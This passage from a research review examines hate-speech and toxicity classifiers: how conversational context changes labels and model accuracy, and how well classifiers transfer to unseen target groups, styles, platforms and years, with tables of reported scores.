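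Finding the spans was hard for prompted models. SpanBERT, a fine-tuned model, had an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Giving models the target group in advance did not help them judge toxicity. RoBERTa's accuracy was 79% without this information and 78% with it, and GPT-4o's fell from 75% to 73%.

Accuracy at judging toxicity ranged from 41% to 100%, depending on the group and the model. Some of that spread must be chance. The test set has 64 texts about Black people and 41 about Muslims, but only 8 about Chinese people and 7 about Arabs, so a single error changes the accuracy for Arabs by 14 percentage points. GPT-4o and Claude tended to do well and badly on the same groups (correlation 0.89). This suggests that the texts about some groups are harder to judge, although a few mislabelled texts in a small group would also lower both models' scores.

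The number of texts about a group did not predict how well any of the models performed on it. Adding labelled posts about a neglected group may therefore not be enough to close the gap. TRuST can't show whether span labels would help, because it trained a separate model for each type of label and did not train the toxicity models on the spans.

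## Does labelling with the surrounding conversation in view help?

Role labels and span labels depend on context inside a post. Most hate-speech datasets leave out the context outside the post, including the comment it replies to (the parent comment), the rest of the thread and the news article under discussion.

A reply that names a group can seem toxic on its own but not when raters also see the parent comment. On a news site, one commenter complained that "they" had ruined the environment in their own country and were now coming to do the same here. Another answered "Do all [GROUP] look alike to you?" and accused the first of bigotry. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos (2021), in *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection*, report that 70% of the raters who saw only the reply called it toxic, while none of those who also saw the parent comment did.

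The parent comment can also reveal an attack. In a Wikipedia discussion, someone asked what would happen if a user was a [GROUP], and the reply began "Pigs Are People Too". In *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020), raters called this reply toxic only when they could see the question. The reply contains the dehumanising comparison, but its target is named in the question, so a classifier that reads only the reply cannot identify the target.

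### How often the parent comment changes a label

Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia talk pages to two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the parent comment and the discussion's title. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were labelled toxic only with the context and four only without it.

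Xenos and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 posts from CivilComments. These posts already had ratings from people who hadn't seen the parent, about ten per post, and five new raters judged each post with the parent in view. The researchers measured a post's context sensitivity as:

δ = share of raters who called it toxic without the parent − share who did so with the parent

For the reply about [GROUP], δ is 70 − 0 = 70 percentage points. The share of "toxic" ratings changed for 33.9% of the posts, falling for 24.2% and rising for 9.6%. When the researchers turned the shares into yes-or-no labels, only 5.3% of the labels changed.

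The 33.9% probably overstates the effect of the parent, because different people gave the two sets of ratings. Suppose each rater has a 2% chance of calling a post toxic, with or without the parent. The share of raters who call it toxic would still differ between a group of ten and a separate group of five about 26% of the time. In most of these cases the group of five would have the lower share, since a stray "toxic" vote is more likely among ten people than among five. The study has no control in which two groups both rate the posts without the parent.

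It is also unclear whether context usually makes comments seem more or less toxic. Xenos and colleagues say their result is consistent with the 2020 study, but in that study more labels changed to toxic than to non-toxic.

Results from a third dataset are closer to those of Xenos and colleagues. The same group of annotators judged each tweet twice, three months apart, first on its own and then with up to five earlier tweets. About 12% of the labels changed, four fifths of them from toxic to non-toxic. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021), one of the researchers reread all 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed and judged that context had been necessary for 55% of them, that annotators had made a mistake in one of the two rounds for 31%, and that the rest were unclear. So about 7% of all labels depended on context.

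The overall figure of five to seven percent is low because most comments are harmless with or without context. Among toxic comments, the share whose label changes can be much larger. Of the 16 Wikipedia comments that raters called toxic with the context in view, nine had seemed harmless without it.

### Why many classifiers gained nothing

Pavlopoulos and colleagues then had crowdworkers label 10,000 comments with the parent comment in view and another 10,000 without it, and trained classifiers on each set. BERT models that read only the comment ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 73% to 76% of the time, compared with 73% to 75% for models that also read the parent. Perspective's rate rose from 79% to 82% when the researchers pasted the parent in front of the comment, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

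The researchers suggest that context-sensitive comments were too rare for the models to learn from, and too rare for errors on them to affect the score. The first explanation is convincing, because only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, which left about 90 for training and 30 for each test. The second is doubtful, because this ranking measure gives every toxic comment the same weight however rare toxicity is.

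Context can still help classifiers on the posts that depend on it. When Xenos and colleagues tested Perspective on all their posts, adding the parent made no visible difference, but it reduced the average error on posts with a δ of at least 20 points in either direction. They also trained a BERT model that predicted δ moderately well from the post alone. Such a model could help build training sets with more context-sensitive posts by selecting them for annotators to label with the parent in view.

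Anuchitanukul and colleagues reviewed earlier context-aware models and found that they were no better than context-blind ones and sometimes worse. The researchers suspected that this was partly due to how the models received the context, since many got the whole conversation as one long text. They built three BERT models that process the conversation and the post separately before combining them. In two of the three, BERT also encodes each earlier comment on its own. The table gives F1 for toxic posts.

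| Test posts | Post only | Conversation as one text | Best of the three new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.413 |
| Reddit, found with hate keywords | 0.803 | 0.669 | 0.811 |
| Gab, found with hate keywords | 0.906 | 0.842 | 0.911 |
| Reddit, labelled for abuse | 0.511 | 0.478 | 0.525 |
| Abusive Reddit posts that needed context | 0.562 | 0.550 | 0.681 |

Joining the post and its surrounding conversation into one text made the results worse in every row of the table, partly because long conversations exceeded BERT's maximum input length. The new models did slightly better than the model that saw only the post, but choosing the best of three for each dataset overstates their advantage.

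The last row is an exception because it covers only the 356 posts that annotators said they needed the context to recognise as abusive. All of them are abusive, so a false positive is impossible and F1 depends only on recall, which is 39% without the conversation and 52% with it. That is a substantial gain in catching hidden abuse, but the test can't show whether the model would also clear a harmless reply such as the one defending [GROUP].

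### When a headline supplies the target

The strongest evidence for context comes from a study of replies to news tweets, *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (Pérez, Luque and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected 56,869 Spanish replies to tweets from five Argentine news outlets that linked to articles mentioning the pandemic. Annotators saw the outlet's tweet and the full article, and marked 8,715 replies as hateful. The researchers then trained a Spanish version of BERT on the reply alone, the reply with the tweet, or the reply with both the tweet and the article.

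With the tweet, F1 for hateful replies rose from 65.5 to 69.7. Adding the article as well gave 68.1. A second set of models had to identify which characteristic a reply attacked, and the benefit varied widely (F1, averaged over ten training runs):

| Hate based on | Reply only | With the tweet | With tweet and article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal record or conflict with the law | 52.9 | 69.9 | 66.8 |
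| Sexual orientation or gender identity | 36.6 | 48.2 | 44.5 |
| Social class | 43.3 | 51.1 | 47.6 |
| Race, nationality or language | 65.3 | 72.0 | 71.1 |
| Being a woman | 38.9 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| Disability | 58.2 | 60.9 | 57.8 |
| Appearance or age | 74.2 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Politics | 61.1 | 62.5 | 64.8 |

The biggest gain comes with comments that are hard to interpret without the headline. One reply calls something "great, an example to others", and readers learn only from the headline that neighbours had beaten to death a young man accused of stealing cars. Insults about someone's appearance are usually recognisable without a headline.

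The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of context, as Pérez and colleagues acknowledge. The model that was given only the reply was trained on labels that annotators chose after reading the article, so some of those labels would have seemed arbitrary given the reply alone.

The classifiers may also have used the headline as a shortcut. When the researchers read the models' errors, they noticed that a word such as "transgender", "gay" or "lesbian" in the headline gave the classifier a hint about the reply. Their sampling could easily have linked such words to hateful replies. They selected articles with at least two replies containing listed slurs or pejorative expressions, then took up to 50 replies to each article. An article about a trans footballer was therefore more likely to enter the dataset if it had attracted abuse. A classifier could learn that replies under such headlines tend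 to be hateful, and might then flag a reply congratulating her.

This risk is plausible but unmeasured. Precision in the simpler hateful-or-not task rose from 71.8% to 74.8% when the tweet was included, so the classifier wasn't simply flagging more replies indiscriminately. But the test articles came from the same selection process, and a shortcut can improve precision there too. Swapping the identity named in the headline while leaving the reply unchanged would test this directly.

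Other kinds of context carry a similar risk. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites an earlier study in which article titles and usernames raised F1 by 5 points. A username can help a classifier just by identifying people who often post hate.

### Why the same method can help in one dataset and not another

Context did little to help in a newer study. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, used 7,388 English and Danish replies. Their annotators could see the parent comment, and the classifiers received the parent and the reply with a separator between them, much as in the Argentine study. Adding the parent comment raised the best classifier's F1 for hateful replies from 0.65 to 0.67. The other three classifiers got worse, one falling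 from 0.55 to 0.37.

Labelling in context and marking where the parent ends are therefore not enough. The difference probably comes from what the context adds. An Argentine headline often names the person or group that a short reply is about. Most of the English and Danish replies are political tweets from users who were not selected for hate, and the definition of hate includes insults over political differences, which are often obvious from the reply alone. The Argentine dataset is also nearly eight times as large, so its classifiers had more examples to learn from about how a reply relates to its context.

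*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* cites a result that fits this explanation. Adding earlier replies to Facebook comments about migrants raised F1 by 6 points in a task that required finding the target.

### Labelling what a comment implies in its thread

Even when annotators see the surrounding conversation, a yes-or-no label doesn't record what that conversation contributed. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had annotators read Reddit threads in six languages and write down the main toxic implication of each comment that had one. The annotators then labelled who the implication was about, whether it concerned that person's or group's situation, qualities or behaviour, and how far the writer seemed to believe or want it.

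In one thread, about Ukrainians at a Pride parade in Warsaw, a user asks why Ukrainians think they may protest in a country that isn't theirs. The user's next comment asks what right "a foreigner" has to tell another country how to run itself. It doesn't mention Ukrainians, but the annotators gave it the same implication as the first comment, that Ukrainian refugees are behaving badly. Another user objects with a crude comparison involving rape, and the annotators marked this reply as counterspeech, an argument against the previous comment. A classifier that relied on individual words could easily get the last two comments wrong.

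Three people labelled each of just under 3,000 comments, and GPT-4o labelled about 125,000 more for training. The human annotators agreed only moderately on whether a comment might be toxic (0.42 on average). Some of their disagreements about a comment's implications were harmless, because a comment can have more than one. Explicit dehumanisation was rare, with 57 annotations in the test set, so the dataset offers little material for studying it.

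GPT-4o had trouble recovering the implications even with the full thread. On 47 English comments that the researchers examined closely, it matched at least one annotator 23 times, gave a different implication 10 times and found none 14 times. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but a classifier trained on its labels could learn to miss the same implications. The main experiments always include the thread, so we can't tell from them how much the thread helped.

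### Prompted models that see the conversation

A developer using a prompted classifier can paste the parent comment into the prompt. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), the prompt has separate fields for the context, the statement and the reply. All the models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did worse on the posts with added conversation than on the dataset as a whole. Those posts may have been harder to classify anyway, so this doesn't prove that the conversation misled the models.

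*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared the same models with and without the parent comment. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 1.25 million comments from CivilComments and treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so discussions appeared to become more toxic as they went on in Haiku's labels, but not in the human labels.

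Including the parent comment in the prompt increased this error for Haiku, even though the parent makes clear that "you" is just the person being answered. Without the parent, the share of replies that Haiku called toxic changed by 1.29 percentage points more per level of depth than the share that raters called toxic. With the parent, this excess rose to 1.59 points. For the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was about 1.4 points with or without the parent.

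Showing Haiku the parent also made its excess harder to remove. Without the parent, replacing "you" with "they" eliminated 67% of the excess across a sample of whole threads. When the parent was shown, replacing the word in both the reply and the parent eliminated only 25% of the excess among replies that addressed someone or whose parent did, so Haiku was evidently also reacting to something else in these exchanges.

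The human raters moved in the opposite direction. Yue and Vance reanalysed the ratings that Xenos and colleagues had collected, counting a reply as toxic if at least half its raters did. By that rule, 7.2% of the replies were toxic according to the original raters, but only 1.2% according to the new raters, who saw the parent. Some of the drop may come from the choice of raters, since the new ones were selected for high accuracy.

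The experiment shows that a model can have the context that makes a word harmless and still count the word as evidence of toxicity. But "you" is not an identity term, and the experiment concerns toxicity in general, so it doesn't establish how a prompted model would treat a group's name in a parent comment.

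## Do classifiers recognise hate against groups, and in settings, absent from their training data?

New groups often become targets of hate. *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups* (Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of virologists, and Raimundo (2024) built a dataset of tweets about the 2022 war between Russia and Ukraine. The training data of an earlier classifier contains few or no attacks on these people, so the classifier has to recognise an attack without having learned the group's name.

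To test this, researchers train one classifier on posts about some groups and test it on posts about another group. They then compare its score with the score of a classifier trained on the tested group. TARGET's posts about new groups and NP2IO's unseen phrases are small versions of this test, but neither study measured how much better a model does after training on the new targets.

### Training on one group and testing on another

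Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, ran the comparison for ten groups. They combined four English datasets whose annotators had recorded whom each post attacked. They then built a collection for each group with equal numbers of hateful posts from each dataset, so differences between groups shouldn't just reflect differences between datasets. In every collection, 30% of the posts were hateful.

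They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 60% of each collection and tested it on the remaining 40% of all ten collections. The table shows the F1 score on hateful posts for five of the groups, averaged over five training runs.

| Trained on hate against | Black people | Jews | Muslims, Arabs | LGBTQ+ people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 78.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 | 23.9 | 28.6 |
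| Jews | 21.2 | 79.9 | 25.5 | 17.7 | 14.3 |
| Muslims, Arabs | 38.6 | 57.3 | 77.0 | 28.0 | 30.1 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 22.2 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 72.4 | 29.1 |
| Women | 48.5 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 57.3 | 70.1 |

Across all ten groups, F1 averaged 69 when the training and test groups matched and 32 when they didn't. A program that flagged every post would have an F1 of 46 (30% precision and 100% recall), and only 10 of the 90 mismatched pairs did better.

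Most of these errors must be hateful posts that the classifiers missed. If a classifier's flags are right at least as often as random flags would be, an F1 of 32 means it catches between 19% and 34% of the hateful posts. It might have caught more with a lower threshold, but Yoder and colleagues report only F1, so it's unclear how much of the failure is due to a badly placed threshold.

The amount of training data also seems to matter. The classifier trained on the largest collection, 27,960 posts about women, transferred best. It even detected hate against men better than the classifier trained on 1,832 posts about men (59 against 47). But size can't explain all the differences, because the classifier trained on 10,544 posts about LGBTQ+ people transferred worse than the one trained on 7,016 posts about Latinx people.

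Transfer was usually better between similar groups. The researchers tested this by pooling the posts into three categories:

| Trained on | Gender or sexuality | Race or ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender or sexuality | 70.9 | 48.1 | 48.4 |
| Race or ethnicity | 41.8 | 76.6 | 73.7 |
| Religion | 30.2 | 56.3 | 78.5 |

A classifier trained on racial hate did almost as well on religious hate as one trained on religious hate. This result probably overstates how well the classifier transfers, because posts about a group that fits both categories went into both collections. People also often treat Muslims and Arabs as one group, and attack Jews in both racial and religious terms. Transfer was weakest from religion to gender and sexuality, where F1 fell to 30.

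Whether a group is powerful or marginalised made less difference. Some theorists argue that abuse of dominant groups, such as men or white people, is a different kind of speech. If so, it might confuse a classifier meant to learn about hate against marginalised groups. Removing this abuse significantly improved results on two of seven datasets, but so did removing hate against other groups that appeared about as often.

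### Memorised names or different stereotypes?

The weak transfer has two obvious explanations. The classifier may have memorised the name of the group targeted in its training data, which is missing from most attacks on other groups. Or it may have learned how people attack that group, which doesn't help because they attack other groups differently. Hiding or penalising names should help with the first problem, but a classifier that has never seen a particular stereotype needs examples of it or knowledge from elsewhere.

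The harmless posts in each collection either had no target label or were about the same group as the hateful posts. If many of them mentioned no group, the group's name would have predicted hate within the collection but been useless outside it. Yoder and colleagues don't report how many posts of each kind there were.

Xi and Singh (2024), in *Tad*, measured more directly which words a classifier used. They trained logistic regressions on HateXplain posts about ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, then found the most influential words with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the words of a text. For religion, six of the top ten were ordinary words for Islam and Muslims or slurs for Muslims. The top ten for ethnicity included "Jews" and "white", and the top ten for sexual orientation included "gay" and "lesbian". This is good evidence of memorised group names, though only in simple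 classifiers.

Yoder and colleagues found evidence of different stereotypes in the posts by looking for the words most typical of hate against each group. Most were names and slurs, but "oven" and "gas" were typical of hate against Jews, "terrorist" and "bomb" of hate against Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" of hate against LGBTQ+ people. A classifier that correctly learned to recognise jokes about ovens still wouldn't recognise hateful remarks about bathrooms. However, these word counts don't show which words DistilBERT relied on.

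Attacks on groups in the same category must share some vocabulary, since DistilBERT's pretraining can't fully explain the better transfer within categories. DistilBERT may have learned during pretraining that "Asian" and "Mexican" are similar words, but the researchers found similar trends with a logistic regression, which has no pretraining and treats the two names as unrelated. Some of the shared vocabulary could still be names, since a post can attack several groups at once.

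Neither explanation fully fits slurs. A slur for one group is evidence of hate that a good classifier should use, but it doesn't help detect attacks on other groups. So a classifier could transfer badly even without identity-term shortcuts.

Both explanations are probably right, but neither study shows how much each contributes. Schäfer and colleagues' adversarial training barely helped with unseen religious groups. This suggests that memorised names aren't the only cause, although the training may not have removed much information about the groups. A cleaner experiment would replace every name and slur with the same placeholder, in both training and test posts, and measure how much of the gap remained.

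### Adapting a classifier to a new group

Classifiers can transfer better to a new group if they are also trained on unlabelled posts about it, a method called unsupervised domain adaptation. Ludwig and colleagues tested three versions and improved F1 on new target groups by 5.8% to 10.7% over baseline methods. These are relative gains, so an F1 of 0.50 would rise to between 0.53 and 0.55.

In some forms of adaptation, a classifier labels the new posts itself and then trains on those labels. According to Xi and Singh, Ludwig and colleagues found that wrong labels can interfere with training and make transfer worse. This is a particular danger with identity terms, because a classifier that wrongly flags neutral mentions of a group would then train on its own mistakes.

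*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach* (2021) describes a program that finds hateful terms in unlabelled posts from a new setting and puts them into the sentence structures of existing hateful posts. This gives the classifier examples of new insults in familiar sentences. However, if the program wrongly identified a group's ordinary name as a hateful term, it would put that name only in hateful sentences and create an identity-term shortcut.

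Xi and Singh's own framework, Tad, adds three parts to an existing network:

1. During training, the network gets a reward for paying attention to words from a lexicon of 6,287 offensive terms.
2. A separate component learns which words matter most for each category of target.
3. A further component estimates how closely a new post resembles the training posts, and the program uses this to weight the predictions.

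The classifiers were trained on two categories of groups and tested on the third. The table shows BERT's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for hateful, offensive and normal posts.

| Tested on | Trained on the other two categories | The same, with Tad | Trained on the tested category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.547 | 0.581 | 0.653 |
| Religion | 0.501 | 0.525 | 0.635 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.454 | 0.514 | 0.566 |

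Tad closed between a fifth and a half of the gap. The average gain across eight kinds of network was 2.4 points. This is encouraging but not very reliable, because the dataset has fewer than 6,000 posts and the scores are averaged over ten passes through the training data, not separate training runs.

Xi and Singh used 20% of the posts about the new groups to tune the networks and tested on the other 80%, so these groups weren't strictly unseen either. Performance generally rose when they used more posts for tuning, so examples of hate against the new group evidently still helped. Too much emphasis on the lexicon lowered the scores. It includes words such as "idiot", which people often use without expressing hatred of any group.

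### Covering more groups in advance

Developers can also try to cover so many groups that few remain unseen. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write short monologues about 34 groups. Each prompt described a character, and many of the characters were derived from hateful posts on the forum 4chan. Two moderation tools and four of the eight language models then labelled each text, which counted as hateful if at least four of the six labelled it hateful. From 791,283 texts, the researchers selected 67,452, half of them hateful, with about the same number for each group.

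They tested the effect on 12 groups for which Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, did badly without fine-tuning. The test posts came from HateBenchSet, another machine-written collection.

| Training | Number of training texts | Average F1 on the 12 groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.1% |
| Only the tested group | about 2,000 | 55.6% |
| All 34 groups | about 67,000 | 79.9% |

For each of the 12 groups, training on texts about all 34 groups worked better than training on texts about that group alone. The difference was largest for Christians, where F1 was 38% after training on texts about Christians alone and 87% after training on texts about all 34 groups.

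The full set includes the tested group, so this is not evidence of success on unseen targets. The full set is also more than thirty times larger, and a tiny model may need more than 2,000 examples to learn to answer "yes" or "no" sensibly, whichever groups they concern. The researchers did not compare against a model trained on the 33 other groups, though they could easily have produced one from the same data.

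Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment that held the number of texts constant, using the network DeBERTa and four test datasets. With 10,000 texts from a single language model, increasing the number of groups from 5 to 34 raised average F1 from 72.4 to 74.7 according to their table, but from 69.1 to 75.8 according to the body of their paper. With 2,000 texts from all eight models, going from 1 group to 34 added 1.8 or 0.4 points, depending on which figures are right. They also report a gain of 10.2 points from covering more groups, but this seems to compare 2,000 texts about one group with 10,000 texts about 34. Covering more groups apparently helps when the number of texts is fixed, but by much less than the 24 points in the table.

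Another test covered hate that emerged after most datasets were collected, on topics including vaccines, masks, the attack on the US Capitol and the war in Ukraine. Three existing models had F1 scores between 61% and 63%. After fine-tuning on 540 new machine-written texts about the same topics, they scored between 70% and 77%. This shows that developers can update a classifier quickly once they know the new topic, but not that the classifier would have worked well without the update.

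Some much larger prompted models did badly on these topics, but their scores are hard to interpret. DeepSeek V4-Flash had an F1 of 83% on hate against Asian people and 2.5% on posts about the Capitol. The researchers' labelling prompt lists race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and origin as the grounds for hate speech. If DeepSeek was given the same definition, it was arguably right not to count attacks on people for their politics as hate speech.

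### From one sentence pattern to freer text

A classifier trained on attacks against a group can still fail when people phrase the attacks differently. In *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) trained three simple classifiers on tweets about gay people, Jews, Muslims and women. These tweets all have a similar structure, with the group as the subject of a negative verb, as in "[GROUP] are contaminating our planet". The researchers then tested the classifiers on other tweets containing implicit abuse, with no restriction on grammar or target.

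F1 fell by 15 to 21 points. The researchers then divided the hateful test tweets by whether their target appeared in the training data, which helps separate the effect of new groups from that of new phrasing. The table gives macro F1.

| Classifier | Same sentence pattern | Freer text, familiar groups | Freer text, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74 | 58 | 52 |
| Random forest | 71 | 52 | 51 |
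| Naive Bayes | 74 | 65 | 57 |

Parent and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar groups are not the main source of difficulty. This is clearly true of the first two classifiers, which lost 16 and 18 points on familiar groups and only 6 and 2 more on unfamiliar ones. It's less true of naive Bayes, which lost about 8 points from the freer text and another 8 from the unfamiliar groups.

The drop on familiar groups can't all be due to grammar, because different teams labelled the two datasets. Many of the test tweets counted as harmless were abusive, just not towards an identity group. Replacing these with plainly harmless tweets, however, made two of the three classifiers perform worse.

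Adding a fifth of the freer tweets to the training set, which must have been only about 160 tweets, sharply raised F1 on the rest, to between 65 and 71. The new tweets evidently weren't much harder in themselves, but the classifiers learned about new groups, new phrasing and the second team's labelling rules from them all at once. None of the three classifiers uses pretraining, so a modern language model would probably lose less performance on new data.

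### New platforms and new styles

Scores also vary a lot between datasets from different platforms. In the PersonaHate study, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of about 85% on machine-written hate and about 56% on a collection from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. A version of RoBERTa trained on 13 hate-speech datasets ranged from 69% to 91%. Some of this variation reflects different definitions of hate, because the YouTube, Twitter and Reddit collection originally had severity scores that were converted to yes-or-no labels.

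*Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection* (2022) tests a debiasing method under this kind of change. The method resembles Kennedy and colleagues' penalty but needs no prepared list of names. It finds terms that are specific to the training source and push the classifier towards "hate", then penalises the classifier for relying on them. The researchers report consistent improvements on the new data, whereas Ramponi and Tonelli's masking usually lowered F1 on new platforms. One possible reason is that the name of a group attacked on both platforms would not be specific to either, so the classifier could keep using it.

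A change of style can matter as much as a change of platform. Explicit hate uses slurs and open insults, while implicit hate uses stereotypes, sarcasm or hints. Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, built a system called CADET that tries to separate what a writer intends from how the writer expresses it:

1. The encoder RoBERTa turns a post into numbers, and further layers divide these into four parts, for the writer's motivation, the target, the style and the context, such as the platform.
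2. Adversarial training discourages the first three parts from containing information about the context.
3. Only the part for motivation goes into the decision about hate.
4. During training, the program flips the style from explicit to implicit or back, and penalises CADET if its verdict changes.

The researchers trained CADET on explicit hate and tested it on implicit hate, then did the reverse, using four datasets. The table shows F1 for the explicit-to-implicit test. HateWATCH is an earlier system that is also designed to separate hateful content from other features.

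| Dataset | RoBERTa | HateWATCH | CADET |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| AbuseEval | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| DynaHate | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

CADET did best on all four, but RoBERTa is a strange baseline here. On IsHate and AbuseEval, its recall was 1.00 and its precision was the same as if it had flagged every post, so it had apparently learned to label everything hateful. A classifier that depends on slurs would be expected to miss hateful posts that lack them. The make-up of the training sets probably caused the over-flagging, so the table may exaggerate how badly an ordinary classifier handles a change of style. HateWATCH is a more informative comparison, and CADET beats it by 0.02 to 0.20.

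Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite explicit hateful tweets in an implicit style while keeping the target and intent. They checked the 1,000 rewrites by hand and kept 375. CADET scored 0.76 on these and HateWATCH scored 0.68. Rewriting tweets this way is a good way to isolate style, but the scored set seems to contain only hateful posts, so a classifier could do well by flagging too many posts as hateful.

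It's also hard to tell which part of CADET is responsible. In one test, F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.75 without the penalty for changing the verdict when the style changes, but only to 0.89 without that penalty and six other parts. Although CADET treats the platform as a source of misleading associations, the study includes no test on a platform or group missing from training.

### Older tweets

How people express hate changes over the years, even within one language and on one platform. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 10,000 Persian tweets, 1,000 from each year from 2013 to 2022. They chose half at random and half to cover the full range of an existing classifier's scores, which avoids the bias of a keyword search. Three native speakers labelled every tweet.

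The next test compared a version of Llama 3 trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 with a version trained on ParsHate tweets from all ten years. The last column gives the results for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. All scores are macro F1.

| Year of the test tweets | Trained on 2020 to early 2023 | Trained on all ten years | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 57.9 | 64.0 | 59.9 |
| 2014 | 57.3 | 66.9 | 56.4 |
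| 2015 | 65.2 | 77.3 | 50.6 |
| 2018 | 76.6 | 79.5 | 70.6 |
| 2021 | 90.9 | 86.6 | 69.7 |
| 2022 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| All years | 74.8 | 79.0 | 68.0 |

The model trained on recent tweets scored about 30 points lower on tweets from 2013 than on those from 2022. Only part of this drop is due to the gap in time. The model trained on tweets from every year also scored 26 points lower on 2013, so the older tweets must be harder to classify for other reasons. Bokaei and colleagues found that the early tweets had a more varied vocabulary and were less often hateful. The difference between the two models, which is between 6 and 12 points for 2013 to 2015, is a fairer estimate of the effect of the missing years. Some of that difference may come from labelling, because the recent tweets belong to another dataset.

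The test also uses newer posts for training and older ones for testing. A platform needs a classifier trained on past posts to work on future ones, and new slang and events may cause different problems from forgotten ones.

Even training on all ten years barely improved detection of implicit hate. Llama 3 had an F1 of 84% on explicit hate but only about 4% on implicit hate. In one missed tweet, the writer asked a group of clerics what colour of rope they would prefer. None of the words is hateful, and readers have to know that the rope stands for hanging. About three quarters of the hate in the dataset is political, so these results may not carry over to attacks on protected groups.

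### A full day of Twitter

The most realistic test is to run classifiers on a random sample of everything people post. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drew 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. On average, annotators labelled 0.7% of them hateful. The study tested Perspective, two small prompted language models and a range of publicly available fine-tuned classifiers on these tweets.

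Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, with tweets ranked from the highest hate score to the lowest. It is 100% if every hateful tweet ranks above every harmless one. Its mean over all models, languages and countries was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the day of Twitter data.

This fall doesn't mean that the classifiers became nine times worse at recognising hate. As in the earlier HateCheck example, precision falls when hate is rarer:

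precision = *r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Here *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the share of posts that are hateful. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 30% of posts are hateful, its precision is 87%. If 0.7% are hateful, its precision falls to 10%, even though its recall and false-positive rate are the same. Much of the difference between the datasets could come solely from their different shares of hateful posts. Low precision is still a problem for moderators, because nine out of ten flags would be wrong.

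The results also varied by language and country. The best model for each had an average precision of 42.9% for India, 37.7% for French, 10.1% for English and 6.5% for Turkish. The best model did not have both precision and recall above 50% in any of the twelve samples.

Tonneau and colleagues examined the errors and found that merely offensive tweets, such as insults with no connection to a group, made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Many high-scoring neutral tweets mentioned someone else's hate speech. In one, the user asked whether it was a political scientist who had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others were replies that might have been hateful, but the annotators couldn't tell without seeing the conversation.

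Academic datasets also focus on different groups from those people attacked most on that day. Political groups were among the most common targets and accounted for up to 66% of the hate in German, including the tweet "Greens are vermin". This mismatch is partly a disagreement about definitions. Under Röttger and colleagues' definition, a political party is not a protected group, so a classifier trained to follow it should not label that tweet as hate.

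The study used models available in August 2024, and its two prompted models had only 8 billion parameters. Current models would very likely rank the tweets better, but hateful ones would be just as rare.

### What was new in each test

The table sorts the tests by what the training data lacked. "Adaptation" means that the method used posts from the new group or setting.

| What was new | Study | What changed between training and test | Debiasing or adaptation method tested |
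|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Yoder and colleagues | One group or category to another | None |
| Target | Ludwig and colleagues | Some groups to new ones | Yes, three kinds of adaptation without labels |
| Target | Xi and Singh | Two categories of groups to another | Yes, Tad, tuned on 20% of the posts about the new category |
| Target, in part | Zhang and colleagues, new topics | Older hate to hate about recent events | Adaptation only, with 540 machine-written texts on the same topics |
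| None of the three | Zhang and colleagues, 12 weak groups | One group or all 34 in training, always including the tested one | None, only broader training data |
| Expression, and some targets | Parent and colleagues | One sentence pattern to freer tweets | Adaptation only, with a fifth of the new tweets |
| Expression | Zhao and colleagues | Explicit to implicit hate, and the reverse | Yes, CADET |
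| Setting | *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection* | One data source to another | Yes, a penalty on source-specific terms |
| Setting | Bokaei and colleagues | Recent tweets to older ones | None, only training data from more years |
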